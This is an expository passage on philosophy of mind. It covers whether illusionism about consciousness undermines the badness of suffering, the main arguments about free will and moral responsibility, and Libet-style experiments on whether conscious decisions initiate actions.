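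Almost everyone would give up any premise in philosophy before giving up "my hand hurts". It is less clear that they should be as certain that the pain is more than a state that grabs their attention and makes them want it to stop. An illusionist can accept the first claim and doubt the second, though many realists find they cannot separate the two.

### Suffering

Strawson has written that if illusionists are right, "no one has ever really caused anyone any pain". He thinks illusionism implies that there is no suffering even in torture or famine.

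Balog develops the worry with a character she calls Zombie-Mary, a brilliant scientist who has never felt anything. Zombie-Mary could learn everything about the human brain, but she would feel no horror or sadness on seeing a road accident, and Balog thinks she could not understand why pain is bad. Our moral concepts depend on our experience of suffering and flourishing. If we are all like Zombie-Mary, those concepts are as illusory as our experiences, and people who came to believe this might stop caring about one another.

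As evidence, Balog cites a study in which people were more reluctant to harm a creature the more they thought it capable of experience. The study does not show that illusionists care less, since they also think that people and animals have experiences. Balog accepts that if illusionism were true, we would have to live with its consequences, so she does not offer them as proof that it is false.

Zombie-Mary is also less cold than she sounds. Balog says she is a physical duplicate of the Mary in Jackson's story, so she would turn pale at the accident, call an ambulance and lie awake that night. The two sides dispute whether these reactions are enough for her to understand that pain is bad.

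Frankish replies to Strawson that we can change our account of something without denying that it exists. Hippocrates argued that epilepsy was not a divine affliction, but he did not deny that people had seizures. Biologists who gave up the vital force did not conclude that nothing was alive. If someone punches Frankish on the nose, he enters a state that he dislikes very much and calls "pain". He and Strawson can both point to that state and disagree about its nature.

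François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, thinks the ethical difficulty is real. His paper *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* examines what illusionists should say about the value of experience. He imagines Piotr, who wakes every night in the worst pain imaginable. For an hour he cannot move or speak, and then he falls asleep and forgets it completely. Piotr's zombie twin goes through the same physical process without any felt quality. Most people judge that Piotr's nights are worse. If they are right, and felt pain has never existed, illusionists may have to revise their view of how bad actual suffering is.

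Frankish answers that we imagine the two cases differently, recalling our own worst pain for Piotr but picturing a rough diagram of desires and judgements for the twin. If illusionism is true, the pain we recalled was itself a functional state, and the twin has one just like it.

Frankish then reverses the example. To imagine felt pain alone, we have to remove every reaction that goes with it. Piotr would not be tense or frightened, would not want the pain to stop, and would not even believe he was in pain. Frankish says he cannot imagine this as excruciating, and would think it less bad than having all the reactions without the felt quality. He concludes that pain is bad because of how it affects us. It seizes our attention, disrupts our thoughts and makes us desperate for relief.

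This is a good answer to the charge that illusionists must be indifferent to suffering, but it does not show that the reactions are all that makes pain bad. A realist can say that pain consists of both a felt quality and the reactions, and that we cannot imagine Piotr's reversed case because the two always occur together in our lives. Frankish's judgement about which half would be worse is also an intuition that others may not share.

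Frankish goes further and argues that illusionism would improve ethics. On his view, if what matters is a private quality, nobody can check which animals have it, and each creature either has it or lacks it. If experience consists of sensitivities and reactions, scientists can study them, and they vary by degrees. We could then ask how we should care about a creature instead of whether we should. But a physicalist who believes in felt qualities can also say that these qualities are brain processes that scientists can study and that come in degrees.

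Frankish admits that science could not tell us how much weight to give an animal's suffering against our own. Science also could not tell us which reactions make a state bad. Two illusionists could agree on everything a hermit crab does when it gets an electric shock, and on everything that happens in its nervous system, but disagree about whether the shock is bad for the crab.

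## Free will in an evolved physical agent

A person who burnt a hand remembers it the next evening, thinks for a second and puts on an oven glove. Most people would call this a free choice, but they could mean several things. They might mean that the person controlled the action and did it for their own reasons, not because of a reflex or a threat. They might mean that the person could have done otherwise, such as leaving the glove on its hook. Or they might mean that the person was the ultimate source of the choice, so that it doesn't trace back to things that were never up to them.

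These powers need not go together, and people who argue about free will are often arguing about different ones. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen writes in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025) that the phrase "free will" is no longer fit for philosophical use. He thinks its only clear meaning in ordinary speech is that nobody forced the person to act, as when Sally signs a contract of her own free will. He recommends being suspicious of any claim about free will that one cannot make without the phrase.

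### Determinism and physicalism

In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), van Inwagen defines determinism as the thesis that a complete description of the world at any instant, together with the laws of physics, entails the complete description at any other instant. If determinism is true, the state of the universe a million years ago settled that the person would put on the glove.

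Physicalism does not imply determinism. Everything could be physical and some events could still happen by chance, as radioactive decay does on most interpretations of quantum mechanics. A world with immaterial souls could be deterministic, if strict laws governed the souls. Determinism also doesn't make thinking pointless, because in a deterministic world a person's thinking about what to do is one of the causes of the action.

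Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* that physics does not support determinism at any scale. According to quantum mechanics, a particle cannot have an exact position and an exact momentum at once. The equations of classical physics fix a single future only if the starting values are exact to infinitely many decimal places, and no finite region of space could hold that much information. The missing decimals matter in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly. In one set of simulations, the paths of three black holes depended on differences smaller than the Planck length, usually taken to be the smallest meaningful distance.

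Physicists have not settled whether determinism is true. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is deterministic, and the claim about missing decimals is a philosophical reading of classical physics, not an experimental result. But most arguments about free will apply either way, because philosophers have considered what would follow if determinism were true and if it were false.

### The judge's hand

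Van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known argument that determinism would rule out the ability to do otherwise. In his example, a judge can prevent an execution by raising his hand at a certain time. He thinks about it calmly, with no pressure, drugs or paralysis, and leaves his hand down. Let *Past* be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge was born, *Now* one at the moment when he could have raised his hand, and *Laws* all the laws of physics.

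1. If determinism is true, *Past* and *Laws* together entail *Now*.
2. If the judge had raised his hand, *Now* would have been false.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made *Now* false.
4. If he could have made *Now* false, and *Past* and *Laws* entail *Now*, he could have made the combination of *Past* and *Laws* false.
5. If he could have made that combination false, he could have made *Laws* false.
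6. He could not have made *Laws* false.
7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

The move from the combination to *Laws* alone relies on nobody being able to change what happened before they were born. Van Inwagen compares the combination to the claim that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and he never visits Alaska, which he can make false only by going to Alaska. As for the laws, he imagines a physicist, Jones, who could build a machine that accelerates protons to twice the speed of light but never does. If Jones has this ability, then "nothing travels faster than light" may be true, but it is not a law.

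David Lewis replied in 1981 that the argument confuses two senses of being able to break a law. In the stronger sense, a person could do something that is itself a breach of a law or that causes one, and Lewis agreed that nobody has this power. In the weaker sense, a person could do something that, if done, would mean a law had been broken, though not by that person. Lewis thought the judge had only this weaker ability. If the judge had raised his hand in a deterministic world, the past would have been almost exactly the same until shortly beforehand, when some tiny event contrary to our laws, perhaps the firing of a few extra neurons, would have led him to raise it. The judge would not have caused that event, and raising a hand breaks no law.

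According to Lewis, the argument fails on either sense of making a proposition false. In the first sense, a person makes a proposition false by doing or causing something that conflicts with it. The judge could not have made *Laws* false in this sense, but the fifth premise is wrong, because raising his hand would conflict with *Past* and *Laws* together without conflicting with *Laws* alone. In the second sense, a person need only be able to do something such that the proposition would then have been false. The fifth premise then holds, but Lewis saw no reason to accept the sixth.

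Van Inwagen had already written that if anyone could make a proposition false by any act, even raising a hand, the proposition would not be a law. The dispute therefore depends on what an ability is. Lewis shows that a compatibilist does not have to credit the judge with superhuman powers, but his judge could act only if an event occurred that the laws forbid and that the judge could not bring about. Many people will find it odd to call that an ability. Notes found after Lewis's death contain a more direct defence. According to Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle, in *Nihil Obstat*, he proposed that a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to it, where an obstacle is something that robustly prevents it. A rope around the judge's wrist would be an obstacle. Lewis could deny that the distant past is an obstacle, but an incompatibilist will say that it prevents the act more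 robustly than a rope would.

In *No Easy Compatibilism*, Cyr and Gilley (2025) point out that denying the fixity of the past and denying the fixity of the laws both have theoretical drawbacks, and they discuss recent authors who try a different route. One of them, the philosopher Christian List, distinguishes a physical description of the world from a description in terms of agents. "The judge is deliberating" is true of an enormous number of arrangements of his neurons. Some of these would lead him to raise his hand and others would not, so more than one future is open in the language of agents even if each arrangement of neurons has only one. List concludes that the consequence argument illegitimately mixes the two levels of description.

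In *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument* (2020), Jonathan Birch considers a version of the consequence argument that links the physical and psychological levels. List's proposal explains why we can't predict a decision from a psychological description, but the judge's neurons are in one particular arrangement, and van Inwagen asked what the judge himself could do.

### A controller who never acts

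Some philosophers think it does not matter whether the judge could have raised his hand. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

In his example, a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black prefers not to intervene unless he has to, so he waits. Perhaps Jones's face always twitches when he is about to decide against this kind of action. If Black sees the twitch, he will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make Jones decide as Black wishes. But Jones never twitches. He decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

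Jones could not have done otherwise, since Black would have stopped him. Yet it seems absurd to excuse Jones because of Black, who played no part in what happened. Frankfurt concluded that we excuse people who act under coercion because the coercion made them act, not because they lacked alternatives. If he is right, people could still be responsible for what they do even if the consequence argument succeeds.

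An obvious objection is that Jones did have one alternative, because he could have twitched. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out this objection, which philosophers call the flicker of freedom. Frankfurt's defenders answer that an involuntary twitch is too slight to make someone responsible. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, though compatibilist, rejects Frankfurt's strategy as a bad argument.

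In his 2025 paper, van Inwagen tries to restore the link between blame and the ability to act otherwise without relying on Frankfurt's principle. In his example, Henry promises to feed van Inwagen's cat but accepts an invitation to join the President at Camp David, and the cat starves. If the cat's death is Henry's fault, there is something he should have done and did not do, such as feeding the cat. If he should have fed it, "You should feed the cat" would have been the right advice. But it cannot be right to advise people to do what they are unable to do. So if the death was Henry's fault, he was able to act otherwise.

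Van Inwagen then adds Nellie the Nefarious Neurosurgeon, who will reverse Henry's decision if he decides to stay at home. Henry decides to go and never wavers, so she does nothing. Van Inwagen thinks "stay at home and feed the cat" is now the wrong advice, because Henry can't follow it. This seems to imply that a surgeon who never touched Henry has relieved him of blame, which many people will find harder to believe than anything in Frankfurt's paper. Van Inwagen can reply that Henry could still have *decided* to stay, since Nellie steps in only afterwards, and that an adviser could rightly have told him to make that decision.

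The ability also does not need to exist at the time of the act. Van Inwagen describes an ambulance driver who goes to the wrong address because methamphetamine has ruined his memory, and a patient dies. The driver could not have remembered the right address by then, but he had chosen to take the drug.

### Nobody makes their own character

Galen Strawson, who thinks that illusionists about consciousness deny the obvious, also thinks he can prove that nobody is ever ultimately responsible for anything. His basic argument, from *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), does not depend on determinism:

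1. When people act for reasons, what they do depends on how they are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are, at least in certain mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how they are, they must have chosen, consciously and for reasons, to be that way.
4. They could have made that choice only if they already had some preferences and values to choose by, and they would have to be truly responsible for those too.
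5. This requires an earlier choice, guided by still earlier values, and so on without end.
6. So nobody can be truly responsible for what they do.

Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible to reward someone with eternal bliss or punish them with eternal torment. He thinks most people believe in this kind of responsibility, which doesn't require believing in heaven or hell. He imagines a shopper on the way to buy a cake with their last ten-pound note who meets someone collecting for Oxfam outside the shop. Whatever the shopper thinks about determinism, it will seem completely up to them whether to give the money.

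Strawson allows that people can change. A bad-tempered man may work on his temper for years and succeed. But whether he tries, how he tries and how well he does will depend on what he was already like.

Compatibilists usually reject the second premise. They hold that people are responsible if they act on their own desires and judgement, free of compulsions and threats, wherever those desires came from. Strawson replies that he means a different kind of responsibility, and he has a point. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, objects that everyday thinking both supports and contradicts the idea that people must create themselves to be responsible. We soften towards a cruel man when we hear about his childhood, but we also blame cruel people without first checking whether they chose to be cruel. If ordinary thought is divided,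 Strawson cannot assume that his demanding notion of responsibility is the ordinary one.

Strawson admits in the interview *The Buck Stops -- Where?* that he cannot live with his conclusion from day to day, though he thinks he can prove it with complete certainty.

### Why chance is not enough

Libertarians think that free choices cannot be determined, but randomness in the brain does not seem to be enough to make a choice free. In a story like one van Inwagen has used, God rewinds the universe a thousand times to the moment before the person reaches for the glove. If determinism is false, the person might put on the glove in about half of the replays and leave it on its hook in the others, with the same memories, thoughts and wishes every time. Nothing about the person explains the difference, so it looks like luck, which does not seem to give anybody control.

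This is the luck objection. Van Inwagen takes it seriously although he believes in free will, and he named one version the *Mind* argument after the journal that often published it. According to Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), those who accept it conclude that free will requires determinism.

The American philosopher Robert Kane made the most determined attempt to give chance a role in free will. He located this chance in moments of struggle, such as when someone is torn between duty and desire and their effort to do right could succeed or fail. Whichever they choose, they were trying to do it and had reasons for it, and the choice helps shape their later character. Strawson answers that the effort itself comes from a character the person did not choose, and that if chance decides whether it succeeds, the person would be "merely lucky" to turn out well.

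Potter and colleagues think both sides have the wrong picture of chance, which they call determinism-plus-randomness. In this picture, the brain is deterministic except when an occasional quantum event changes its course. They know of no evidence that single quantum events, or single neurons firing, generally sway decisions in mammals. In their view, the brain is noisy all the time, so its present state never fully determines what it will do next. The noise already provides alternatives, so the remaining question is how an animal makes happen what it wants and prevents all the other things that could happen.

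This changes the luck objection. If noise is a constant hazard that an agent has to master, the agent's control need not come from the noise itself. But then the control comes from the machinery that masters the noise, and a machine with equally good machinery and no noise would seem to have as much control. Indeterminism gives the agent alternatives but does not make it the ultimate source of the choice between them.

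### What selection built

Dennett, who argued against qualia, defended free will for most of his career. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he argued that determinism does not make everything inevitable, because "inevitable" means unavoidable and evolution has produced animals that are good at avoiding things. A creature that sees a thrown stone and ducks has avoided a blow, even if the laws of nature ensured that it would duck. Over millions of years, animals came to anticipate dangers farther ahead. Humans then acquired language and began to ask one another for reasons, which taught them to consider their own. Dennett thought that free will is as real as money or music, which also depend on human practices.

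He saw randomness mainly as a nuisance. Potter and colleagues quote a passage in which he describes a robot explorer whose designers have made it resistant to random disturbances. Being deterministic does not make the robot any worse at exploring.

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, Potter's co-author, tells a similar history in *Free Agents* (2023) but aims to show more with it. He thinks of agency as an organism's power to make things happen for its own reasons, and calls it "the defining feature of life itself" (quoted in Publishers Weekly). A bacterium detects sugar and swims towards it because its ancestors survived by finding food. Sugar therefore matters to the bacterium, whereas nothing matters to a rock, which rolls wherever forces push it. Nervous systems later allowed animals to interpret their surroundings in more complicated ways, and humans can also think about their own motives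 and try to change them.

Mitchell believes that this history makes the whole organism a cause. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, he and Potter ask whether the organism itself acts, or only some biochemical pathway or group of neurons inside it. In the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors say that the physics of particles does not fully determine what happens, so a system's organisation can help determine it. They do not think this changes the laws of physics.

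Mitchell may not need this gap. The exclusion argument is weakest for decisions, because a decision can be a brain process, just as a pump can be a set of blades and pistons. If Dennett is right, a person who decides to use an oven glove makes a difference whether or not physics determines everything that happens. But Mitchell does need the gap if he wants people to have several futures open to them in van Inwagen's sense.

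Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, goes further in Dennett's direction and treats the old quarrel about determinism as a distraction. He describes free will as a form of control that animals evolved in order to deal with other agents, whose intentions they have to infer. It involves six capacities that come in degrees:

- simulating situations that are not present
- generating goals from one's own needs
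- producing alternative courses of action
- working out social norms and governing oneself by them
- keeping to plans over time
- recognising one's actions as one's own

This approach is more useful to a scientist than asking only whether people are free, because a researcher can test how much of each capacity a child, a crow or an artificial system has. It does little to answer Strawson, who never doubted that people can plan and restrain themselves.

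### What Sapolsky denies

Robert Sapolsky, a neurobiologist at Stanford, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Determined* (2023). He traces an action back to what the neurons did a second earlier, then to that morning's hormones, the stresses of recent months, adolescence, childhood, the womb, genes, culture and the evolution of the species. He finds no point in this chain of causes where free will could enter, and concludes that nobody deserves blame or praise. According to a news report quoted in Mind Matters' *Can Evolution Create Free Will?* (2023), he thinks we should treat drunk drivers who hit pedestrians like drivers who have a sudden heart attack. A review of his book and Mitchell's in Undark (2023) raises a similar question about a man who opens fire in a school.

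Sapolsky and Mitchell disagree about whether a person's biology and history leave only one thing the person can do next. This is a factual question, but it will be hard to settle because nobody can put a brain back into exactly the same state and watch what it does. Showing that childhood stress or a hormone makes an act more likely is not enough to support Sapolsky's view, since Mitchell accepts that such things influence people. Sapolsky would need evidence that all the influences together leave only one possible act.

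Sapolsky and Dennett disagree mostly about what free will requires. They could agree on every causal step from the womb to the oven glove. Dennett would point out that the drunk driver, unlike the driver with the failing heart, could understand a warning about drink-driving and act on it, and that we have this kind of difference in mind when we hold people responsible. Sapolsky could accept the difference and reply that the drunk driver did not choose to be someone who ignores warnings. This is Strawson's argument with biological detail added, which makes it more vivid but doesn't show that people lack control.

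### Life without desert

The philosopher Derk Pereboom also denies that people have the free will required for what he calls basic desert. Someone deserves blame in this sense just for having knowingly done wrong, whatever good or harm the blame does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, all such sceptics share this denial, and they reject retributive punishment, resentment and other backward-looking responses.

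Pereboom's argument against compatibilists uses four versions of a case in which Professor Plum kills a man for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly, as he often does. In the second, they programmed him at birth. In the third, his community trained him strictly in selfishness, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In every version, Plum acts on his own desires and meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Most people excuse Plum in the first version, and Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any version and the next.

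Compatibilists can reply to Pereboom's sequence of cases in two ways. Some say that Plum is to blame even in the laboratory if he really reasons and responds to reasons. Others say that he is excused there because another agent is using him, whereas ordinary causes involve no such agent. I expect most readers to find the sequence somewhat persuasive and to be unsure which step to reject.

Pereboom thinks that if he is right, we could still detain dangerous people, much as we quarantine blameless carriers of a disease, and we could still ask wrongdoers to see what they have done and change.

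The Israeli philosopher Saul Smilansky calls his view of free will illusionism, which is unrelated to the claim that experiences lack felt qualities. He holds that ultimate responsibility is impossible, and that the control compatibilists describe is real and morally important but not enough for full justice. He thinks most people have an illusion of ultimate freedom, and that this is largely good because morality and self-respect would suffer without it. In 2008, the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students cheated more after reading a passage against free will, which seemed to support him, but later attempts to replicate the result failed. If Smilansky is wrong about these effects, it is harder to justify leaving people with a false belief.

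The table shows where these writers part company.

| | Does the past fix a single future? | Do people control actions by their own reasons? | Is anyone the ultimate source of their choices? | Do people have free will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | it makes no difference | yes | no, and nobody needs to be | yes |
| Mitchell | no | yes | no, and nobody needs to be | yes |
| Sapolsky | yes, as far as behaviour goes | yes, but history produces the reasons | no | no |
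| Pereboom | it makes no difference | yes | no | not the kind that desert requires |
| Smilansky | it makes no difference | yes | no | only in part |

Most professional philosophers share Dennett's compatibilism. PhilPapers' *Free will* reports that 59 per cent of 1,758 respondents to the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will. In a comparison with the 2009 survey, compatibilism rose from 59 to 63 per cent, while libertarianism and the denial of free will each fell by a point or two. The figures don't show which of the three powers respondents had in mind.

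### Does the will have a hard problem?

Most philosophers in the same survey also believe in a hard problem of consciousness, so many must find experience deeply puzzling but not free will. This combination is reasonable. Chalmers himself listed the deliberate control of behaviour among the easy problems. Controlling an action by one's reasons means having a mechanism that registers reasons, weighs them and adjusts what one does, so a full explanation of the mechanism would also explain the control. Evolution can explain such a mechanism in the same way it explains eyes.

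The ability to do otherwise raises a different kind of difficulty. Lewis and van Inwagen were arguing about the meaning of "able", so they could have agreed about every neuron in the judge's brain and every law of nature and still disagreed about what he was able to do. Neither more neuroscience nor a non-physical mind would settle their disagreement.

A soul would not make anyone the ultimate source of their choices either. Strawson considers a self that stands apart from a person's character and decides whether to follow it. Even if this self is immaterial, it must decide as it does either because of how it is, which it did not choose, or partly by chance. Ultimate sourcehood may therefore be impossible anywhere, so if scientists never find it in the brain, that is no evidence that there is more to the mind than the brain.

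Felt pain differs from ultimate freedom because nobody has shown that the idea of felt pain is contradictory. Many people also think that to seem to be in pain is to be in pain, but hardly anyone thinks the same of ultimate freedom. Strawson can therefore consistently say that the sting of a burn cannot be an illusion and that the radical freedom of the shopper outside the cake shop must be one.

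The hard problem may still arise when we explain a person's reasons for acting. The person put on the glove because the burn had hurt. If Mørch is right that pain moves us by how it feels, a description of the mechanism that leaves out the feeling also leaves out part of what controls the action. A zombie twin would also reach for the glove, but whether it would do so for the same reason depends on whether the reason was the hurting itself or, as Papineau would say, a brain state that is the hurting.

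## Whether conscious decisions start our actions

Since the 1980s, several scientists have argued that the brain begins a voluntary movement before the person is aware of deciding to make it. Someone who puts on an oven glove would probably say that their decision set their arm moving, but these scientists think that gets the order wrong. Most of their argument goes back to an experiment by the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet.

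### Libet's clock

In 1965 the German researchers Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke studied people who moved whenever they chose. They used electroencephalography, or EEG, which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. On average, the voltage slowly became more negative for a second or more before each movement. They named this shift the readiness potential. It is hardly visible in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

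Libet wanted to know when the conscious intention to act appears. He later explained that, on the traditional view of free will, this intention should appear before or at the start of the readiness potential and so command the brain to act (Libet, 1999).

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested six right-handed students, though one student's EEG recordings were too weak to be of much use. Each student looked at the centre of a small round screen while a spot of light circled its edge like the second hand of a clock. The spot took only 2.56 seconds to go round, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms). The student waited for one full turn, then flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. The experimenters asked the students not to plan the movement but to let the urge "appear on its own".

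Electrodes on the forearm detected when the muscle became active. The spot kept moving for at least another half-second, so its final position was no clue to the answer. The student then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Each series had 40 movements.

In other series, the students reported when they became aware of actually moving, or sat still and reported when they felt a faint pulse on the hand. The experimenters knew when each pulse occurred, so they could measure how accurately the students used the clock.

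On average, the students reported feeling the urge to move 204 ms before the muscle became active. They judged the pulses to have come about 50 ms earlier than they did, and correcting for this error puts the urge about 150 ms before the movement. In the series where the students said they had planned none of the movements, the readiness potential typically began 535 ms before the movement, about 340 ms before the reported urge. In the series where they had planned some of them, it began more than a second before the movement. The averaged potential started before the average reported urge in all 37 series.

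Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain usually starts even a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously. But they thought the urge to move came early enough for the person to stop the movement, and called this a conscious "veto". Students had told them that they sometimes felt an urge, let it pass and waited for another. The researchers also said that their evidence did not rule out conscious control of actions that follow deliberation.

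Libet's veto is an awkward compromise because a decision to stop presumably also has brain activity leading up to it. If unconscious preparation means the urge isn't the true start of an action, it should also mean the veto isn't the true start of a refusal. Libet needed a reason to treat the two differently.

A simpler objection is that the students had already decided to move. *The performance of mind* points out that they formed the conscious intention to flex a finger before any readiness potential began, and only their awareness of the exact timing came late. They flexed their wrists instead of tapping their feet because they understood the instructions and had agreed to follow them.

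### How reliable are the reported times?

The students said they were aware of moving 86 ms before their muscles became active. Libet and his colleagues suggested that they were noticing the brain's command to the muscles rather than the movement itself. Alternatively, people may not be very good at timing such events.

The reports also depend on what people reported first. The students placed the urge about 50 ms earlier in sessions where they had first practised reporting when they moved. In later experiments by other researchers, only people who started by reporting their movements gave the pattern Libet found. Those who started by reporting their intentions gave similar times for the intention and the awareness of moving.

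*A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined the results of 43 studies with 804 participants. The table compares its averages with Libet's. For comparisons involving the readiness potential, the table uses Libet's figures for series of unplanned movements.

| | Libet and colleagues, 1983 | Braun and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity begins | 535 ms before movement | 698 ms before |
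| Person reports intending to move | 204 ms before | 122 ms before |
| Person reports being aware of moving | 86 ms before | 13 ms after |
| Gap between brain activity and intention | 343 ms | 479 ms |

The rows for the meta-analysis draw on different sets of studies, so the gap is not simply the difference between the first two figures. Only six studies, with 53 participants in total, measured the gap, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 344 to 614 ms. Braun and colleagues conclude that the results support Libet's ordering, but that there is remarkably little evidence for a finding so many people have relied on.

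Errors in reporting could account for tens of milliseconds of the gap, perhaps a hundred, but probably not all of it. A more serious doubt is whether the readiness potential marks a decision at all. In a 2002 experiment, Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller measured a related signal, the lateralised readiness potential, which is specific to the hand about to move. Their participants reported the intention to move before this signal began.

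People may also find an urge because the experimenter has asked them to look for one. *Tuning into the brain* (2025), which reanalyses five earlier experiments, argues that the readiness potential contributes to people's reports of intention and may trigger those reports in some experiments. If people judge that they intend to move partly by picking up on this activity, we should expect the activity to come first.

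### Why averaging backwards produces a slow rise

Suppose a share price wanders at random, and someone averages the charts of the week before each time it reached 100 dollars. The average will climb towards 100, because every chart ends there and prices seldom jump far at once. The climb doesn't show that traders decided a week in advance to push the price to 100. The average also leaves out the many weeks in which the price started to climb and then fell back.

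Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argue that the readiness potential arises in much the same way. In their model, a quantity *x* stands for activity in the parts of the brain that prepare movement. In each short interval of time Δ*t*, it changes as follows:

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + random noise

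*I* is a weak, steady push that comes from the participant knowing they are supposed to move before too long. The leak, *k*, drains more activity when *x* is high. The participant moves when *x* reaches a fixed threshold.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *I* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5 per second. The push and the leak balance when *x* is 0.2, so activity hovers around that level. If the threshold is 0.3, the person moves only when random fluctuations carry *x* up to it. Because the leak is slow, a fluctuation takes a second or two to fade, so if *x* is high now, it was probably fairly high a moment ago. Ignoring the fact that *x* cannot have reached the threshold earlier in the recording, its average is roughly 0.22 three seconds before the movement, 0.24 two seconds before and 0.26 one second before. The average rises smoothly, although no event in the brain marks the start of the rise.

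Schurger and his colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, then used the same settings to predict the shape of the readiness potential. The prediction accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the average curve up to 150 ms before the movement.

They then ran a version they called *Libetus interruptus*, in which participants heard a click at unpredictable moments and had to press the button at once. If activity is always drifting up and down, people should react fastest when it is near the threshold. As predicted, the voltage before the click was more negative in the fastest third of responses than in the slowest third. Participants could not have been preparing for a click they could not predict, and the team excluded the few trials in which someone had been about to move anyway.

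Libet and his colleagues considered a model of this kind in 1983. They replied that something must set off the drift towards the threshold, and that this trigger would still come before the conscious intention. The reply assumes that the drift starts when the averaged potential does. In Schurger's model, the fluctuations go on all the time, and the apparent starting point comes from the averaging. The brain commits to moving when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 ms before the button press. Schurger's participants reported the urge 152 ms before it, so on this model the long delay between the decision and awareness of it disappears.

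The philosopher Adina Roskies, who co-wrote a review of this research, said in a Dartmouth article (2021) that the new interpretation undermines "all the reasons to think it challenges free will". Schurger and colleagues were more cautious and said they had shown only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity.

Later work supports both sides. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that EEG recordings became more alike from trial to trial as people approached a self-initiated action. This suggests a consistent process of preparation, which the model can reproduce only by also assuming that the noise decreases before people act. According to Technology Networks' *How the Brain Initiates Spontaneous Actions*, Jake Gavenas and others have since simulated spontaneous activity in simple networks of neurons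 to investigate where such slow rises come from. *Probing for intentions* indicates that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

### Choices that matter

Participants in Libet's experiment had no reason to flick their wrist at one moment rather than another. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared pointless choices with meaningful ones in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. They showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, participants chose which charity should receive $1,000. In others, both charities received $500 whichever button the participant pressed.

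People took an average of 2.3 seconds to make the meaningful choices and one second to make the arbitrary ones. Their meaningful choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the arbitrary ones. Chance would produce a match 50 per cent of the time.

The team found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but none before the meaningful ones. In the last second before a choice, the voltage fell significantly in 14 of the 18 people when the choice was arbitrary, but in only five when it was meaningful. The meaningful choices were slower, which might have blurred the signal, so the team compared each person's faster meaningful choices with their slower arbitrary ones. This brought the average times to within a quarter of a second of each other, and the difference in readiness potential remained.

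The evidence that the readiness potential was completely absent is weaker than the evidence that the two kinds of choice differ. By one statistical measure, the evidence for its absence was inconclusive, though it became moderate when the team measured the voltage from a different starting point. In another experiment, participants had a stronger readiness potential when their decisions earned a reward than when they did not, so having something at stake does not always remove it.

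Maoz and his colleagues did not ask people when they became aware of deciding, so their experiment does not show that conscious thought produced the donations. But it does make it risky to use experiments on wrist movements to draw conclusions about decisions that people make for reasons, such as whether to keep a promise. In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in 49 adults as they made free choices. They tested whether such choices involve the same gradual gathering of evidence that researchers observe when people judge what they see. If free choices do, the brain may make a decision over time rather than at a single instant.

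### Predicting a choice seconds ahead

In 2008 *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, by Soon, Brass, the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues, reported signs of a choice much earlier than Libet had found them. People in a brain scanner watched a stream of letters that changed every half-second, and pressed a button with either the left or the right index finger whenever they felt the urge. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they made the decision. In nearly 89 per cent of cases, it was a letter from the last second before the movement.

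The team trained a computer program to tell left choices from right ones using patterns of activity in small regions of the brain. Patterns in an area at the very front of the brain carried information about the choice seven seconds before people said they had made it. Brain scans register changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of neurons, so the true lead may have been as long as ten seconds. That is far too long to be explained by people misreading the clock. The team also checked that the information was not left over from the previous press. Bode, He and colleagues (2011) later repeated the procedure with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*.

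However, *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts the accuracy of the early predictions at only 55 to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the program would predict about 12 presses in 20 correctly, compared with about 10 for a coin toss. This is good evidence that the earlier activity has some connection with the choice, but it doesn't show that the brain had already made it. Perhaps people begin each trial with a slight leaning towards one hand that they can easily overcome. When they have no reason to prefer left or right, it may be enough to determine which they choose.

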